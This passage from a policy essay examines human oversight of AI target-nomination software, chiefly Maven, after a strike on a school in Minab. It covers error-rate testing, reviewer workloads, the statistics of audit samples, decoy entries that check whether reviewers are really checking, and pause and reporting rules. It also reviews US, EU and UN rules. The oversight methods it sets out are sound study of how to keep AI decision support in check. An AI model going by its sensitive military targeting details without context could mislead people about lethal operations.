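In the best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts, which comes from early tests on tanks, Maven scored 60% and the analysts 84%. In snow, Maven's rate fell to 30%, according to Just Security. A force that had tested it only in good weather would have had no reason to expect this. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another, and that armies have been using the battlefield as a testing ground. A force could instead have the system nominate targets in the new area, check them against independent evidence, and attack none of them until the results are in, which would take days or weeks.

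Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act contains a standard for such tests, which it applies to weapons. A system's error rate must not exceed a trained human operator's. This standard would be too weak for target lists, because software also increases the number of nominations. If people produce 100 nominations with ten errors and software produces 1,000 with 50, the software has half the error rate but makes five times as many errors.

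Limiting the number of targets per reviewer deals with volume directly. At half an hour each, one person can check 20 targets in a ten-hour day. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, so 17 reviewers could have checked them all, and 34 could have checked them twice. The 1,000 targets of the first day would have needed 50 reviewers, or 100 for two checks. These are small numbers of reviewers compared with Maven's more than 100,000 users.

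These figures are optimistic because some buildings take days to investigate, a recent image may not exist, and trained targeting staff are scarce. But the Pentagon has recruited on this scale before. According to Center for Civilians in Conflict research cited by Just Security, by the end of 2024 it had hired more than 160 people to prevent and respond to civilian harm, many of whom worked in the targeting cycle.

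A reviewer can also open a file, wait half an hour and click "accept" without checking it. To find out whether reviewers are checking, a force could add some entries that it knows to be false and count how many the reviewers reject. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers reject 30 of 50 false entries, they are probably missing about 40% of comparable real errors. Staff would have to remove the false entries before the list went any further.

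Second reviewers are most useful if they form an opinion before seeing the software's label, as participants did in the aircraft experiments, and if they have a source of information that the first reviewer lacked. They should also report to a different supervisor from the first reviewer. If the general who wants 100 targets by morning supervises both reviewers, both will feel the same pressure.

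### How large an audit has to be

Reviewers remove errors from a list one by one. An audit estimates how bad the list is by checking a random sample. If a share p of the nominations is wrong, a randomly chosen nomination is right with probability 1 − p, and all n nominations in a sample are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is whatever remains. For that chance to be at least 95%, the sample must satisfy

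1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong nomination, auditors need a random sample of 29 if 10% of nominations are wrong, 149 if 2% are, and 299 if 1% are. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same answers. At half an hour each, 299 checks take about 150 hours, or a working week for four people. The sample size barely depends on the length of the list, so 299 checks would serve for 3,000 nominations or 30,000.

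If all 299 turn out to be correct, an error rate of 1% or more is unlikely, since a list that bad would pass at most one time in 20, but the list may still contain some errors. An audit also finds only the errors in its sample. If 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a sample of 149 will catch about three and miss the other 17. A failed audit is therefore a reason to review every entry or discard the list.

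The formula assumes that auditors recognise every wrong nomination they see, which they will not do if they rely on the same data as the system. If they recognise only a share d of the errors, p × d replaces p in the formula. For example, if 2% of nominations are wrong and auditors recognise one error in four, the effective rate is 0.5%. Auditors checking the sample of 149 would then have a 53% chance of finding an error, and would need 598 checks to raise that chance to 95%.

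When a record is outdated, d can be zero. An auditor who compared the Minab entry with the military's target database would have marked it correct, and checking every entry the same way would not have exposed the error. Auditors need a source the system did not use, such as a new satellite image, an aid agency's register or a telephone call to someone in the city. Without one, a clean audit does harm, because commanders will have more confidence in a list that nobody has really checked.

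Auditors can save work by looking where errors are likely. If a list of 1,000 nominations has ten errors, all among the 100 oldest entries, auditors who sample the whole list face an error rate of 1% and need 299 checks. If they sample only those 100, the rate is 10% and they need only 29. To do this they need to know each entry's age, which is another reason to store the dates.

### Pausing and reporting

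*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in the online magazine Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the Pentagon has been speeding up its targeting without a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Officers went on choosing targets in Iran after Minab. By contrast, aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide in 2019 after two crashes, before investigators had finished their work.

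An armed force cannot halt a whole campaign so easily, because the enemy may still be shooting. An enemy could also provoke a pause by staging an atrocity or by moving children next to a command post. A narrower rule would suspend only the kind of target nomination that failed. After Minab, it would have suspended nominations of fixed buildings whose records nobody had recently updated, and let attacks on missile launchers continue.

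What triggers the pause is just as important. If the pause began only when the military accepted that it had killed civilians, the United States would not have paused by October, when it had still not accepted that it had killed anyone at Minab. The early damage assessment would be a better trigger, because it pointed to American responsibility within a week.

Public reporting doesn't delay strikes, but its accuracy depends on whom the military counts. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the Pentagon's figure for 2025 leaves out everyone killed in air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. By mid-2026, such strikes had killed more than 200 people suspected of drug trafficking, all of whom Just Security considers civilians. Upstream errors can also distort casualty figures. If software wrongly lists a baker as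 a fighter and nobody investigates his death, the military will count him as a fighter.

A more informative report would give the share of strikes that began with a software nomination, audit results, and the number of records staff corrected. An enemy would learn very little from totals published six months later, although the force would have good reason to keep the thresholds secret.

### What changed after Minab

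Central Command has adopted some of these safeguards. Bloomberg reported the changes in September 2026, and *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary on the American Jewish news site The Yeshiva World, lists them. Working with Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven, the command made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also draws on more public information about civilian activity near targets and has tighter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

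These changes address the failure well, because reviewers no longer have to notice every problem themselves. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst sees the flag and drops the target, the false entry stays in the database, and someone using a different tool may find it again. A force also needs a rule that whoever confirms such an error must get the database corrected by a deadline.

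Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg that bad intelligence could still lead to deadly mistakes. One reason is that people may check less, as they reportedly did before the strike. For example, if a list has 20 outdated entries and analysts checking by hand find half, ten remain. If Maven flags 16 and the analysts keep checking the rest as before, about two remain. If they stop checking, four remain, which is still better than ten. But if Maven flags only eight and they stop checking, 12 remain, which is worse than without the software. The Pentagon has not published the share of outdated entries that Maven now flags.

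Public information also protects some places better than others. The Minab school had a website and a directory listing, but a village bakery may have neither. An analyst who has come to rely on online searches to identify civilian sites could take finding nothing about the bakery as confirmation that the building is military.

There is little evidence that adding AI makes targeting safer, and Shabibi found none in Somalia. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how AI has weighed the same factors. An armed force loses those human checks if it uses Maven's new flags to replace its analysts rather than help them.

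### The military case for speed

American commanders value these systems mainly for their speed. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper as saying that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, so that leaders could decide "faster than the enemy". In a sworn declaration for a lawsuit, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to Maven's workflows when the military used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the number of users had quadrupled and that targeting took less time to coordinate, and described Maven's tools as amplifying human judgement.

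A slow review can also lead to deaths. A launcher that a force could have destroyed at noon may fire at one o'clock, and aircraft face more danger for every hour that enemy air defences survive. If speed shortens a war, fewer civilians may die in total, even with more mistakes.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counterinsurgency would work against an opponent such as China. It also reports that the Pentagon, in its plan for reducing civilian harm, insists that its methods suit both kinds of war. Deptula has a point about pace, because a force fighting a small armed group can often watch one house for days, but against China it might have to hit thousands of targets before it lost its own airfields. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer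 of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but expects lawmakers to find it hard to loosen restrictions quickly as the software improves.

The case for speed is strongest for targets that move, so rules can exempt them from the half-hour check. If 100 of the 1,000 first-day targets are launchers and aircraft, that leaves 900 buildings, which 45 reviewers could check in a ten-hour day. Staff could also spread that work over the months before a war, even one with China, since an armed force usually knows about fixed targets long before it attacks them. The hardest cases are buildings that a force discovers during the fighting and wants to attack at once, because the delay from a second review is a real drawback there.

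The claim that speed wins wars has less support. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. A slower campaign might have done no better, but this one did not bring a quick victory.

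### Which American rules apply?

Most rules on military AI were written with autonomous weapons in mind, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the spread of modern AI into many other operations is now more urgent. The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09 (2012, last updated in 2023), requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not govern a program that suggests a bakery to a commander as a target, because the program is not a weapon.

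Section 1524 of the House of Representatives' defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this includes planning, target development and the choice of weapons, and Clark calls the extension a "big change". The revised directive would have to cover testing, training, human intervention and the ability to trace how a decision was made. But the Pentagon would write the details and could leave the limits vague.

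The Senate's bill has more detailed requirements. Its section 1647 covers both autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. It would require tests in realistic conditions, training in how to question and override the software, and a central record of failures. Commanders would have to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force". The commander in the bakery case could have done all three, but did not know there was any reason to stop the strike.

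Just Security identifies several other gaps in the bills. They contain little about AI that develops targets before anyone decides to attack, or about the pace of a campaign, and none of the Senate proposals systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before a system enters service. Most of the proposed records are for technical failures, and Minab might not qualify as one because a program that correctly displays an old entry has not malfunctioned.

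Some of the separate bills have useful ideas. Kirsten Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, *S. 4656* (2026), would require further human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs, and Adam Schiff's would require tests in settings with a realistic number of civilians. But the House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) aims to ensure that a human makes the final decision to use lethal force, which would have made no difference to the bakery. Negotiators have to merge the two chambers' defence bills into one, which normally reaches a vote in December or January.

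Congress has already required some of this oversight. The 2026 defence act orders the Pentagon to set up a team to assess its AI systems, with closer scrutiny for riskier uses, as Americans for Responsible Innovation explains. The Institute for Law & AI lists this among the act's most important AI provisions, along with one on waivers for autonomous weapons.

A statute may still achieve little if the Pentagon disregards it. In 2022 the department adopted a strategy for reducing civilian harm that called for mapping civilians' locations before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and fired inspectors general. The law still required parts of the programme, but Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian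 harm reduction program* (2026) describes an inspector general's finding that the department had begun to shut it down anyway. Lawmakers complained at a hearing in May. They could apply more pressure by withholding money for Maven until the Pentagon produced its test results.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough. They were apparently speaking to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that can hold hearings but cannot draft laws, so they had less influence than "told Congress" suggests. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, but nobody from the Pentagon or its suppliers.

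### Europe and the United Nations

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble says that international law is the more appropriate framework for these. Yet the Act contains some of the safeguards that target lists need. Its rules for high-risk systems mention automation bias. They also require at least two people to separately confirm any remote identification of a person, such as a facial recognition match, before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt the police and border authorities. A supplier that sells the same software to an airport and an army has to meet these rules only for the airport.

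The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers decision support. More than 50 states have endorsed this American initiative. They promise, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, to train staff to avoid automation bias, and to use data sources and methods that their own specialists can audit. The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. Human Rights Watch objects that such initiatives rely on an abstract language of "responsibility", which can obscure states' existing duties under international law, such as verifying targets.

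In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly affirmed in Resolution 79/239 that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. In a later resolution, 80/58, it arranged informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 between governments, companies and other groups. Neither resolution binds states to particular safeguards, nor can the informal exchanges.

Before the exchanges, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states agreed rules on matters such as data, testing and human control. This would stop software like Lavender, as its users described it, from proposing people to kill. It would also stop software from accurately nominating missile launchers, and states that are using such software in a war are unlikely to agree. They might accept a narrower rule that lets software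 take a target off the list or send it back for review, but add one only with independent evidence. Under that rule, software that found the school in Minab on a public map could have delayed the strike, and the label "arms store" alone could not have put the bakery on the list.
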